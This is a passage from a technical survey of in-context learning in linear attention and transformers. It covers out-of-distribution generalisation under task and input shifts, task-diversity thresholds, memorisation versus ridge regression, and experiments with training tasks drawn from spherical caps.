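| 82 per cent | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 100 per cent | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With k = d/5, there are two training tasks for every strong direction but fewer than one for every four weak ones. That is far too few for the layer to learn the weak directions, and task variance in those directions leaves less signal in the strong ones. Concentrating the training tasks in the strong directions therefore improves performance there, while sacrificing performance in the weak directions. With unlimited tasks, the layer can learn both, so ignoring the weak directions becomes a disadvantage.

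Letey and colleagues obtained the power-law result by evaluating their formula and did not repeat it with the softmax transformer. The result shows that matching the test distribution is not always optimal, but it does not give a rule for choosing better training tasks. The best concentration depends on k and on the test distribution, which is often unknown when training begins.

### Beyond Gaussian tasks

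The stored matrix A depends on the tasks only through their second moments, the average products of their coordinates. A single linear-attention layer therefore learns the same A from a training set of Gaussian tasks as from one with a few very large tasks among many small ones, if the two sets have equal second moments.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained models on regression prompts of 64 examples, using task distributions with lighter or heavier tails. Heavier tails produce very large task vectors more often. With unlimited training tasks, lighter tails gave the best results under small shifts, but heavier tails did better under large ones. With few training tasks, poorer generalisation to new tasks offset the advantage of heavier tails.

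Bayes-optimal prediction would show the same pattern, because a Gaussian prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, while a heavy-tailed prior shrinks large estimates proportionally less. One layer of linear attention cannot adjust its shrinkage to the size of the estimate. For isotropic tasks without noise, it would learn the same matrix however heavy the tails of the task distribution are, as long as the variance is finite. The theory based on covariance therefore leaves out the heaviness of the tails, which affects how robust larger models are to a shift.

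Letey and colleagues also assume that the inputs are independent of the task. This is often false in language, where questions about chemistry and geography contain different words. Li and colleagues model this dependence by shifting the inputs in each prompt towards the task vector. When the strength of this shift is 1/√d and N = d, their approximate formula gives an error of 0.2 without noise, compared with 0.5 for independent inputs. Examples typical of the task therefore carry more information about it, and a theory that assumes independent inputs can underestimate how much the model learns from a short prompt.

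The test labels need not come from a linear function. Zhang and colleagues prove that when both training and test prompts are long and the inputs keep their training distribution, the layer's prediction approaches that of the best linear function for the test labels. For example, if the input is a single number from a standard Gaussian and the label is its cube, the average of y_i x_i approaches 3, so the layer predicts three times the query. This is the best linear rule, but its mean squared error is still 40 per cent of the variance of the labels.

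## Training on tasks or inputs confined to a subspace

Longer training prompts can compensate when training tasks vary little in some direction, but not when the tasks don't vary in that direction at all. If the training tasks are confined to a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, the trained linear-attention layer recovers none of a test task's component in the directions where they don't vary.

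Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and are isotropic, the labels have no noise, and every training task is a multiple of (1, 0). The layer learns to estimate the first weight and set the second to zero. Given a long prompt from the task (2, −1), it estimates the weights as (2, 0) and predicts 6 for the query (3, 2), but the correct label is 4.

The layer projects the task vector onto the training line. If a task vector of length 1 makes an angle θ with that line, the layer recovers the component along the line, of length cos θ, and loses the perpendicular component, of length sin θ. The squared error is therefore sin²θ, which is 0.25 at 30°, 0.75 at 60° and 1 at 90°, where the layer does no better than always predicting zero.

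Two subspaces of dimension r have r principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For two lines, the only principal angle is the ordinary angle between them.

### One training subspace

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) use principal angles to measure task shift. In their single-subspace model, the training tasks have variance 1 in each of r directions, plus a tiny variance ε in every direction. The test tasks come from another r-dimensional subspace, tilted so that all r principal angles equal θ. The inputs are isotropic throughout. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* uses a similar structure, in which all tasks share a low-dimensional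 feature matrix.

As ε goes to zero and the prompts then become long, the test error of one layer of linear attention approaches

r sin²θ + σ².

Always predicting zero would give r + σ², so the layer loses the same share sin²θ as in two dimensions. If the principal angles differ, the sum of their sin² values replaces r sin²θ.

Kwon and colleagues compared this formula with the error of a six-layer GPT-2 model, using d = 20, r = 5, 150 examples per prompt and no label noise. With enough examples, the two matched. The prompts contained enough information for OLS to solve all of them exactly from 20 examples onwards. The GPT-2 model had learned a method that worked only in the training subspace, even though its architecture can support much better regression than one layer of linear attention.

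### Why a little variance can be enough

The formula depends on the order of the limits in ε and prompt length. Kwon and colleagues let ε go to zero first. If ε stays fixed while the training prompts get longer, the layer eventually recovers every direction, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues.

The share of the task that the layer recovers in a missing direction follows from the earlier formula for uneven tasks, with a variance of ε in that direction and a total variance of r + dε. For d = 20, r = 5 and no noise, this gives:

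| Variance ε in the missing directions | Share recovered, N = 200 | Share recovered, N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.04 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 0.01 | 28 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 0.1 | 74 per cent | 99.6 per cent |

The experiments used ε = 0.00001. At that level, the 15 missing directions together contribute 0.003 per cent of the label variance, so learning them would hardly lower the training loss. This may also be why the GPT-2 model did not learn them.

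A training set can therefore span the whole space in the mathematical sense and still act like a subspace in practice.

### Several training subspaces

In their second model, Kwon and colleagues draw each training task from one of two orthogonal subspaces, with equal probability. The test tasks again come from a subspace at an angle θ to the first, which now lies between the two training subspaces. The probability of drawing a training task from this region goes to zero as ε does, but the layer's error no longer depends on θ.

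For example, suppose half the training tasks are multiples of (1, 0) and half are multiples of (0, 1). No training task has two nonzero weights. But if the multiples have variance 1, each weight has variance 1/2 across all the tasks and the two weights are uncorrelated, so the average covariance is half the identity matrix. One layer of linear attention stores a matrix that depends only on this average, so it learns the same matrix as it would from isotropic tasks. On long prompts, it estimates (2, −1) correctly and predicts 4.

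Kwon and colleagues prove a bound for finite prompts as well. For any tolerance δ between 0 and r, the error stays below σ² + δ at every angle if

M ≥ N > (2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1).

With r = 5 and no noise, reducing the error to 5 per cent of the error from always predicting zero requires more than 209 examples, and reducing it to 1 per cent requires more than 1,089.

Their exact formulas also let us compare training sets. The table gives errors as ε goes to zero, for d = 20, r = 5, N = M = 200 and no noise, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

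| Angle of the test tasks | One training subspace | Two training subspaces | Isotropic training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30° | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 60° | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 90° | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Adding the second subspace slightly increases the error on tasks from the first, because the layer now responds in ten directions instead of five and picks up more sampling error. A second theorem covers any number of equally likely, mutually orthogonal training subspaces. The test subspace can be any weighted combination of them, provided the squared weights sum to 1. The required prompt length grows roughly in proportion to the number of training subspaces.

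The result depends on one layer of linear attention being unable to represent a choice between the two training lines. The Bayes-optimal predictor makes that choice because it assumes every task lies on one line or the other. Given a long, slightly noisy prompt from the task (2, −1), it would estimate the task as (2, 0), which fits better than any multiple of (0, 1), and predict 6. The linear attention layer therefore does worse than the Bayesian predictor on training tasks but better on combinations of them.

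A full transformer might be able to learn to choose between subspaces, but the GPT-2 model trained on two subspaces did not fail in this way. With long prompts, its error was close to zero at every angle. This may be because choosing would have helped little in training. Without noise, ordinary regression in the ten directions that the two subspaces span needs only ten examples, and the prompts had 150, so choosing the right subspace first would reduce the error only near the start of the prompt. Choosing would help more with shorter or noisier training prompts, so the GPT-2 result may not hold for them.

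### Nonlinear functions and fine-tuning

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern with cosine functions. The inputs were single numbers between 0 and 1, and the functions were combinations of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). A GPT-2 model trained only on multiples of the first cosine did worse as the test functions included more of the other two. Another model was trained on multiples of all three, but with only one cosine in each prompt, and its error was negligible on all the mixtures tested. An experiment with three Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian inputs, gave the same result.

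These functions are nonlinear in x, but each is a weighted sum of three fixed functions. The experiments therefore show that a transformer can learn the relevant features and then combine them in new ways. Only the models trained on a single cosine or polynomial were tested on functions that need a feature absent from training, and they failed.

Kwon and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with a rank-r LoRA update is enough to extend a layer trained on one r-dimensional subspace to the 2r-dimensional span of that subspace and a second one, because the original weights already handle the first r directions. In five runs of fine-tuning on tasks from the full span, gradient descent recovered the predicted directions almost exactly.

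### Whether success inside the span is out-of-distribution

Tasks between the training subspaces are out of distribution by the usual definition. When ε is zero, almost every task in the ten-dimensional span of two five-dimensional subspaces lies outside the training distribution, because the subspaces have zero volume in that span.

For one layer of linear attention, however, this kind of generalisation follows from accuracy on the training subspaces alone. For fixed inputs, the layer's prediction is linear in the labels, so its prediction for the sum of two tasks is the sum of its predictions for each. If those two predictions are accurate, their sum is too. A softmax transformer has no such guarantee, so the GPT-2 result is more informative.

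"Recombination" describes this more precisely than "generalisation to new tasks", because the model handles new combinations of directions that were all present in training. Kwon and colleagues suggest that many reported successes under task shift are of this kind. In support, they repeated a test from earlier work, training on isotropic tasks in five dimensions and testing on tasks with unequal variances in randomly rotated directions. The error approached zero as the prompts got longer. Since isotropic tasks span the whole space, every task shift in such an experiment stays inside the span, including the scaled task vectors that Garg and colleagues used.

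The explanation is plausible for linear regression, but the span condition is not enough to predict how a larger transformer will behave. Task vectors from even a narrow cap of a sphere span the whole space, yet a model flexible enough to learn the shape of the cap may not treat them like isotropic tasks. For ordinary language tasks, it is unclear which vectors would represent the tasks, so researchers cannot check whether a new task lies in the span.

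### A more general definition of task diversity

*In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines task diversity without referring to subspaces. In the paper's problem, each prompt has a hidden invertible matrix B, and the label for an input x is the vector y that solves By = x. Such equations arise, for example, when a computer solves a differential equation on a grid.

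One layer of linear attention now has two relevant weight matrices, P and Q, and on long prompts with input covariance Λ it predicts

P B⁻¹ Λ Q x.

The correct output is B⁻¹x. Setting P = I and Q = Λ⁻¹ gives this for every B, but training on a narrow set of matrices may also allow other solutions. Suppose every B in training is a 2×2 diagonal matrix. If P = diag(1, 2) and ΛQ = diag(1, 1/2), the factors of 2 and 1/2 cancel, and the layer is exact on every training task. If B⁻¹ has nonzero off-diagonal entries at test time, the layer halves one of them and doubles the other.

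Cole and colleagues call a training distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if, in the limit of long prompts, all weights that are optimal for training are also optimal for the test. The same training distribution can therefore be diverse enough for one shift but not for another.

They describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for generalisation under task shift. It is sufficient because, with enough data, training leads to weights that are close to optimal for training, and the condition makes those weights optimal for the test too. If the condition fails, some weights minimise the training loss in the long-prompt limit but are not optimal at test time. Minimising that loss therefore does not guarantee generalisation, though a training run might still find good weights.

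The span condition for ordinary regression follows from the same definition. With isotropic inputs and long prompts, the stored matrix A is optimal if Aw = w for every training task w. If the tasks fill only one subspace, both the projection onto it and the identity matrix satisfy this condition, but the identity would also solve every test task. Finite training prompts favour the projection, because responding in the missing directions would only add sampling error. If the tasks fill several subspaces, Aw = w holds throughout their span, so the training distribution is diverse relative to any test distribution inside that span.

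However, the training tasks do not always need to span the task space. In the linear-system problem, the 20 × 20 matrices form a 400-dimensional space, but in the long-prompt limit, three randomly chosen matrices are enough to rule out every P and Q except those equivalent to P = I and Q = Λ⁻¹. Three are enough because the labels are vectors, so each training task constrains the weights much more than a task with single-number labels does. The number of tasks needed for diversity therefore depends on the form of the problem as well as its dimension.

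For tasks from the training distribution, Cole and colleagues bound the error by a multiple of

1/M + 1/N² + 1/√k,

where k is the number of training tasks, each with one prompt, and the test prompts are no longer than the training prompts. Under a further technical condition, the last term improves to 1/k. They conjecture that sufficiently diverse training tasks satisfy this condition. The first two terms have the same form as in Zhang and colleagues' result for ordinary regression.

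Even when trained on diverse tasks, the layer stores the inverse of a single input covariance, as in ordinary regression, so its predictions are wrong for every B unless the test inputs have the same covariance.

### Inputs confined to a subspace

When the inputs, rather than the tasks, are nearly confined to a subspace during training, the small variance outside it can harm predictions. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1.01 in some directions and 0.01 in others, and the test inputs swap the two. With long prompts, the layer stores 1/0.01 = 100 for a direction that now has variance 1.01. It overestimates the weight there by a factor of 101, so its squared error in that direction is 10,000 times that of predicting zero. Kwon and colleagues find that the error under such input shifts grows as 1/ε², where ε is the small training variance.

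If the variance in some directions is exactly zero, the stored matrix has no correct value in those directions. All the training inputs lie in the subspace, so the weights that act outside it do not affect the loss and gradient descent does not change them. The layer's response to inputs outside the subspace therefore depends on its starting weights.

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested restrictions on inputs and tasks separately in a full transformer. Their set-up followed that of Garg and colleagues, with a 12-layer GPT-2 model, d = 20, 40 examples per prompt and no label noise. They trained one model with inputs confined to a random ten-dimensional subspace and tasks unrestricted, and another with task vectors confined to the same subspace and inputs unrestricted.

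They tested the first model on inputs from the training subspace, from the ten directions at right angles to it, and from the full space. The model did well in the training subspace but much worse outside it, while OLS worked on all three. When they mixed the two sets of directions, the error rose steadily as the share from outside the training subspace grew. The model trained on restricted tasks showed almost the same pattern when the test tasks moved outside its training subspace.

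Hill and colleagues also trained models on task subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions. Error on tasks from the training subspace levelled off once the number of examples reached the subspace's dimension, whereas OLS would need 20 examples in both cases. The models had therefore learned to use the restriction, which helped on short prompts from the training distribution but left them unable to solve tasks outside the subspace.

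A model trained on restricted inputs with noisy labels also performed poorly on inputs from outside its subspace. With unrestricted inputs, training with label noise produced a model that performed much like ridge regression, even on test prompts without noise. This agrees with the earlier finding by Akyürek and colleagues that the amount of shrinkage a model learns depends on the training noise.

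### What the failures imply about least squares

Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers do not learn OLS. The experiment with restricted inputs is better evidence for this than the one with restricted tasks, because OLS remains optimal when only the inputs are restricted. When the tasks are restricted, the best method for the training prompts is regression within the subspace rather than OLS in all 20 dimensions. The model's failure in the restricted-task experiment therefore rules out that it learned a general OLS method, but not that it learned a sound regression method with a restrictive prior.

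Hill and colleagues tested whether the model trained on restricted inputs runs OLS on the part of each input inside the subspace and ignores the rest. The transformer's error differed from the error they computed for this method, which rules out a clean projection followed by OLS. But the model's first layer processes directions outside the subspace through weights that received little or no training on them, so the model may still use a method resembling least squares that these inputs disrupt. Testing this would require retraining only the input weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

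They also argue that the transformer differs from OLS even on training-distribution prompts, because OLS had an error several orders of magnitude lower once there were enough examples. This is weaker evidence because, without noise, OLS is exact except for rounding, so any approximate method will look far worse on a logarithmic scale. Ridge regression also had a much higher error than OLS in the same comparison.

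The experiments provide less evidence about transformers trained on unrestricted inputs and tasks, the models that earlier researchers compared with OLS. Those models might still use something close to least squares on inputs within their training range, but their errors on rescaled inputs show that they also depart from it. Hill and colleagues confirmed this departure for inputs between half and ten times their usual size, and found that training on three scales greatly reduced the error at other scales.

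### A spectral signature of unfamiliar prompts

Hill and colleagues then looked for signs of the failure inside the model. For each prompt, they collected the model's internal vector at every input position, just before the final step that turns it into a prediction. They put these vectors into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which gives the directions in which the vectors are largest and their size in each.

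On prompts from the training distribution, two directions dominated and were nearly the same from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call these two directions a spectral signature. For the model trained on restricted inputs, prompts from outside the subspace gave a flatter and more variable pattern, without stable leading directions.

To use the signature as a detector, they measured how closely each prompt's two leading directions matched the usual ones, then defined a region that should contain 95 per cent of familiar prompts. The shares of new prompts inside this region were:

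| Model's training inputs | Test inputs in the subspace | Test inputs at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted to the subspace | 94 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Unrestricted | 91 per cent | 93 per cent |

The orthogonal prompts produce an abnormal pattern in the model that did not train on such inputs but not in the unrestricted model, which shows that the prompts are not unusual in themselves.

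In the restricted model, the two directions also accounted for about 90 per cent of the squared length of the readout vector, the weights that turn the internal vector into a prediction. The next eight directions accounted for less than 1 per cent. On prompts from outside the subspace, the share of the first two fell to 35 per cent and that of the next eight rose to 39 per cent, so the prediction depended on directions that normally have almost no effect on it.

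Hill and colleagues report a significant correlation between the strength of the signature and the model's error. However, they calculated it on familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, and the two groups differ in both signature strength and error. That difference alone could produce the correlation, even if the signature did not predict which prompts within a group have larger errors. The evidence supports using the signature to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not yet to estimate the error on an individual prompt.

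A small test on Qwen3-4B, a language model released in 2025, gave a similar pattern. The prompts contained examples of a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded 43 per cent of words correctly for a shift of 13, which is common in online text, and 10 per cent for the rarer shift of 4. The internal directions were also less consistent for the shift of 4. With only two shifts and 150 prompts for each, the test cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of other differences between the two ciphers. For instance, encoding and decoding are the same operation for a shift of 13 but not for a shift of 4.

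## How many training tasks are needed, and how widely spread

Training on a subspace leaves out some directions. Even when training tasks vary in every direction, they may be few in number or cover only part of the task space. Number and spread are separate, since a million task vectors close to one axis are less widely spread than ten vectors along ten perpendicular axes.

### A fixed list of training tasks

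To study the effect of the number of training tasks, Raventós and colleagues drew k task vectors from a standard Gaussian before training. They built each training prompt from one of these vectors, with new inputs and label noise. The main experiments in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* use d = 8, up to 16 examples per prompt and noise of variance 0.25. The team trained an eight-layer GPT-2 model on 128 million prompts, so with 1,024 tasks, each task appeared about 125,000 times.

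As in the earlier example with two training tasks, the Bayes-optimal predictor for a list w₁, …, w_k averages the listed tasks:

ŵ = Σ p_j w_j, with p_j proportional to exp(−(squared error of w_j on the examples) / 2σ²).

Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 is the best predictor for tasks drawn from the Gaussian that the list came from. It does slightly worse than the finite-list predictor on the training tasks but much better on new ones. Since training minimises the error on the listed tasks, it favours the finite-list predictor.

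With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the finite-list predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and its training loss stayed above the lowest achievable value. By 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression on new tasks. The finite-list predictor was still much worse on these, so the list was still too sparse for memorisation to work on them.

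To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, extra training moved the model away from ridge and towards the finite-list predictor. With 32,768 or more, it moved the model closer to ridge. They place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks and expect the change to become abrupt as the number of prompts per task grows without limit.

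Approximate memorization of the training tasks does not explain the result either. The transformer did better on new tasks than a Bayesian predictor that replaced each training task with a narrow Gaussian around it, even when the Gaussian's width was chosen to give the best results on those new tasks.

When d rose from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶ tasks, or about 2,000 per dimension. Covering the task space densely enough for memorisation would require a number of tasks that grows exponentially with d. For a smaller four-layer model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that model deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger model can store more tasks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate.

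### Tasks and prompts in linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derive a much lower threshold for one layer of linear attention. They use the high-dimensional limit that Letey and colleagues later extended to uneven tasks, and measure the gap between a model's error on new tasks and its error on the training tasks. With long prompts, plentiful training data and no label noise, the gap is

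1 − k/d

when k is less than d, and zero when k is greater, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

This follows from the span condition. For k ≤ d, k random task vectors span k of the d dimensions, so on average a share 1 − k/d of a new task's squared length lies outside their span. With less training data, the gap doesn't vanish at k = d, but it shrinks in proportion to d/k as the number of training tasks k grows.

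One layer has a threshold near d tasks, while the transformers of Raventós and colleagues needed about 2,000 times as many. The thresholds measure different things. The matrix that one layer stores depends only on the second moments of the tasks, so the layer cannot represent the finite-list predictor, and it cannot memorise individual tasks once they cover every direction. A transformer can memorise them, and Raventós and colleagues measured the number of tasks above which further training stops moving it towards doing so.

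Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with two softmax attention layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap depended mainly on k/d and approached zero slightly before k = d. This supports the scaling with d, but these models trained on fixed sets of 4,000 to 64,000 prompts, while Raventós and colleagues used 128 million. The threshold near k = d may therefore not apply to models trained for much longer on the same tasks.

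Training also requires enough prompts, not only enough distinct tasks. The stored matrix has d² entries, and without regularisation the theoretical error peaks when training includes about d² prompts. In 100 dimensions, a layer could therefore need only a few hundred distinct tasks but well over 10,000 prompts. The transformers' error also peaked, and the number of prompts at the peak grew roughly as d².

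In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) use only one prompt from each of T training tasks, so T is also the number of prompts. They train one layer of linear attention by stochastic gradient descent and bound its excess error over the best fixed matrix. For isotropic inputs, the bound is of order d²/T, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the d² prompts in the theory of Lu and colleagues.

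When the input variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next, Wu and colleagues replace d² with an effective dimension that can be much smaller. If each direction has half the variance of the previous one, the bound no longer depends on d. Directions with almost no variance contribute little to the labels, so errors in the model's matrix entries for those directions have little effect on its predictions. They present this result as consistent with the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. But it does not explain why transformers avoid memorisation, because no task is reused in their training setup and their model cannot memorise a list of tasks.

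### Whether the general solution lasts

When trained on fewer tasks than the threshold, a transformer can learn the general solution and then lose it. In the smaller model of Raventós and colleagues, predictions first approached ridge regression and later moved towards the finite-list predictor. The training step at which they were closest to ridge grew as k^0.47, where k is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks roughly doubled it. Above 1,024 tasks, the models did not follow this pattern and were still getting closer to ridge after two million steps.

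Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found the same sequence in a two-layer transformer with d = 8. Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression before memorising the tasks. Those trained on 182 or 256 ended up between the two solutions, and those trained on 362 or more stayed near ridge until training stopped. This threshold is far lower than the eight-layer model's, so a number of tasks that is enough for one model and training procedure may not be enough for another. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, in several settings, models trained on a moderate number of tasks also generalised early and did so less well later, while models trained on many tasks often kept generalising.

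Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In Bayesian inference over a network's weights, the preferred solution after n samples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ log n,

where λ is a measure of the solution's complexity. For example, if memorisation lowers the loss by 0.001 but raises λ by 50, the general solution wins until n reaches about 670,000. A longer list makes memorisation more complex and reduces its advantage in accuracy, so the switch comes later.

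Their estimates of λ partly support this account. The complexity of models that memorised the list rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the ridge solution around the point where models began to learn ridge temporarily. It then unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. The account also implies that models should eventually memorise any finite list, and they leave open why models above the threshold stayed near ridge. They suggest several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training, models losing the ability to change, or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

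Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, derive the sequence for kernel regression, a method that combines fixed functions of the prompt and learns simple functions from fewer prompts than complicated ones. They expand the finite-list predictor as a polynomial in the inputs and labels. The simplest term applies the average training task, μ, to the query. The next important terms have degree three, because each multiplies a label, an input and the query. If the listed tasks vary equally in all directions, the estimate up to this point is

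ŵ = μ + (N / (N + d + 1)) (h − μ),

where h is the average of y_i x_i over the prompt. When μ is zero, this is the rule that one layer of linear attention learns from isotropic tasks.

The remaining terms pull the estimate towards particular training tasks. They depend on statistics such as skewness and kurtosis (the heaviness of the tails), whereas a Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance. A model that has learned the predictor only up to degree three therefore generalises, and learning the rest makes it worse on new tasks. In this theory, more tasks help mainly because a longer random list of tasks has statistics closer to those of the Gaussian it was drawn from.

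To test this, Turnbull and Simon kept the number of tasks fixed and changed their statistics. In three dimensions, they chose four tasks with zero mean and equal variance in all directions, which puts them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed random features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly from these four, and did not memorise them even after a billion prompts.

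They also trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, adjusting each list to have zero mean and equal variance in all directions. With an ordinary random list, the model eventually memorised the tasks. Reducing the kurtosis statistic to 30 per cent of its original value delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the model close to ridge regression for the whole run. This is strong evidence that the number of tasks is not in itself what matters, although such balanced lists are unlikely to occur in ordinary training data.

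Turnbull and Simon describe the general solution as an underfitted version of the memorising one. Raventós and colleagues had argued that underfitting alone does not explain the threshold, because training the smaller model for four times as long did not move it. That longer training may still have been too short to settle the question if the time needed to memorise a list of tasks rises steeply with its length.

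### Tasks from part of the sphere

Goddard and colleagues instead varied the spread of tasks by changing the half-angle φ of their spherical cap, measured from its centre to its edge. A half-angle of 90° gives half the sphere, and 180° gives all of it. They trained 12 transformers of the GPT-2 design, each with ten layers, at 15° intervals of φ. Each prompt had 50 examples with d = 10 and a new task vector. Training used about 7.4 million task vectors in all, so a shortage of tasks cannot explain a failure.

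They then measured the error in bands 5° wide at increasing distances from the cap's centre. Models with φ below about 120° had low error inside their cap and higher error outside it. Above about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere on the sphere. With label noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

These caps cover most of the sphere because, in ten dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The 120° cap contains 94 per cent of the sphere and the 135° cap contains 99.3 per cent. The models therefore generalized to a small remaining region, but it includes vectors as far as 60° from the nearest training task, or 45° in the noisy case, which are clearly different from anything in training.

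The threshold doesn't seem to depend on the share of the sphere that the cap covers. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere, yet Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle. The threshold was also the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

Models generalised to some extent with φ well below 120°. Those with φ of at least 45° did better near the opposite pole than a method that picks the closest vector in the cap. They could also solve tasks whose vectors were shorter than 1, though every training vector had length 1.

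When the inputs came from a cap and the tasks from the whole sphere, a less regular transition occurred at about 105°. Goddard and colleagues suggest that too little variety in the training inputs may explain the failures that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found under covariate shift.

### Number and spread together

In another experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, four for each combination of 12 cap angles and ten list lengths from 4 to 2,048 tasks. They called a model's generalisation good if its error was below 1 per cent of the largest possible error for vectors in the region tested. The results fell into three regimes:

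| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Poor | Poor |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Many, from a wide cap | Good | Good |

Models trained on wide caps needed more tasks to perform well inside the cap, since the same number of tasks covers a wide cap more thinly. But more tasks do not compensate for a narrow cap. In the main experiment, even millions of them did not produce a general method.

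The transition also occurred in other problems, but at different angles. For classification, where the label shows whether w·x is positive, it came at about 135°. Goddard and colleagues also used a small neural network with 12 weights as the hidden function. The transition came at about 60° when all 12 weights formed one vector on a sphere, but at about 135° when the weights of the network's two layers came from separate spheres. So 120° is not a general constant, and even the same kind of function can have very different thresholds depending on how its parameters vary.

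### Why a Bayes-optimal model would fail outside the cap

When φ is 120°, every vector in the cap has a component of at least −0.5 along the cap's centre. The Bayes-optimal estimate is an average of such vectors, so its component is also at least −0.5. The vector at the opposite pole has a component of −1, so the squared error there is at least 0.25, however long the prompt is. Without noise, the estimate generally settles on a single vector in the cap, and the error is then at least 1, which is no better than always predicting zero.

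In the 480-model experiment, good performance near the opposite pole means a squared error below 0.04. A model that achieves this after training on tasks from a 120° cap cannot be Bayes-optimal for those tasks. Goddard and colleagues attribute its success to its failure to reach that optimum, which would minimise its training loss. The models that Raventós and colleagues trained on finite lists of tasks also generalise because they fall short of the optimum for their training tasks.

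Specialising helps on short prompts. When the prompt contained few examples, models with φ up to about 90° beat OLS on tasks inside their own caps. These models could start from a good guess, while OLS has no information about the cap. The model with φ = 15° did worse than OLS on long prompts, where the examples alone determine the task.

This advantage can be calculated for a model that has not yet seen any examples. Predicting with the average task of a 30° cap in ten dimensions gives an error of 0.21 on tasks from that cap, compared with 1 for predicting zero. For a 120° cap, the error is 0.999, so learning the cap's shape barely reduces the training error. Label noise keeps prior knowledge useful over more examples, which may be why the noisy models needed a wider cap to generalise.

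### Testing the linear theory on caps

Even a narrow cap spans the whole space, so the span condition alone would predict no threshold. But a narrow cap has very little variance along its central direction. For a 30° cap in ten dimensions, one layer would need training prompts of about 480 examples each to recover even half of a deviation from the average task in that direction.

The one-layer rule for zero-mean tasks also wrongly predicts equal error on the task vectors w and −w. Its output is proportional to the labels, so reversing the task vector reverses the prediction and leaves the error unchanged. A model trained on a narrow cap should then do very well at the opposite pole, where the transformers failed. But the rule was derived for zero-mean tasks, and the tasks in a cap do not average to zero.

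*In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) provides a more suitable rule. It adds a small feed-forward network to the attention layer, which lets the gradient step start from a stored task vector μ instead of zero:

ŵ = μ + A · (1/M) Σ (y_i − μ·x_i) x_i.

The best μ is the average training task. On a long prompt, the remaining error is (I − A)(w − μ), which is larger for tasks further from the average.

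The errors below come from applying both rules to the caps used by Goddard and colleagues, with d = 10, training prompts of 50 examples, no label noise and an unlimited test prompt. The test task is at the opposite pole, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Half-angle φ | Length of the average task | Error, zero-mean rule | Error, rule with stored mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.002 | 2.9 |
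| 60° | 0.60 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| 90° | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 120° | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The rule with a stored mean predicts failure for narrow caps and success for wide ones. Once the cap widens to 120°, the average task is almost zero and the tasks vary nearly equally in all directions, so the layer does almost as well as one trained on the whole sphere.

In Turnbull and Simon's theory, a model learns the average task first. This fits Goddard and colleagues' finding that a transformer trained on tasks from a 45° cap initially used only the component of each input along the cap's centre, which is the direction of the average task, and learned to use the other directions later.

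The linear rule does not explain the threshold, because its error falls gradually as the cap widens, whereas the transformers changed abruptly. The rule also predicts that the transition depends on dimension, but the transformers' threshold stayed near 120°. In three dimensions, the rule's error at the pole opposite the cap's centre is 3.3 times as large after training on a 120° cap as after training on the whole sphere. In ten dimensions, it is about 1.4 times as large. As the dimension grows further, the predicted transition moves towards 90°, because almost the whole sphere then lies close to the equator, 90° from the cap's centre.

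An explanation based on the small gain from learning a wide cap's shape has the same weakness, because that gain also depends on dimension. Goddard and colleagues leave to future work a theory of the threshold and a study of how general solutions develop during training.

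## Evidence from mixed function classes and language models

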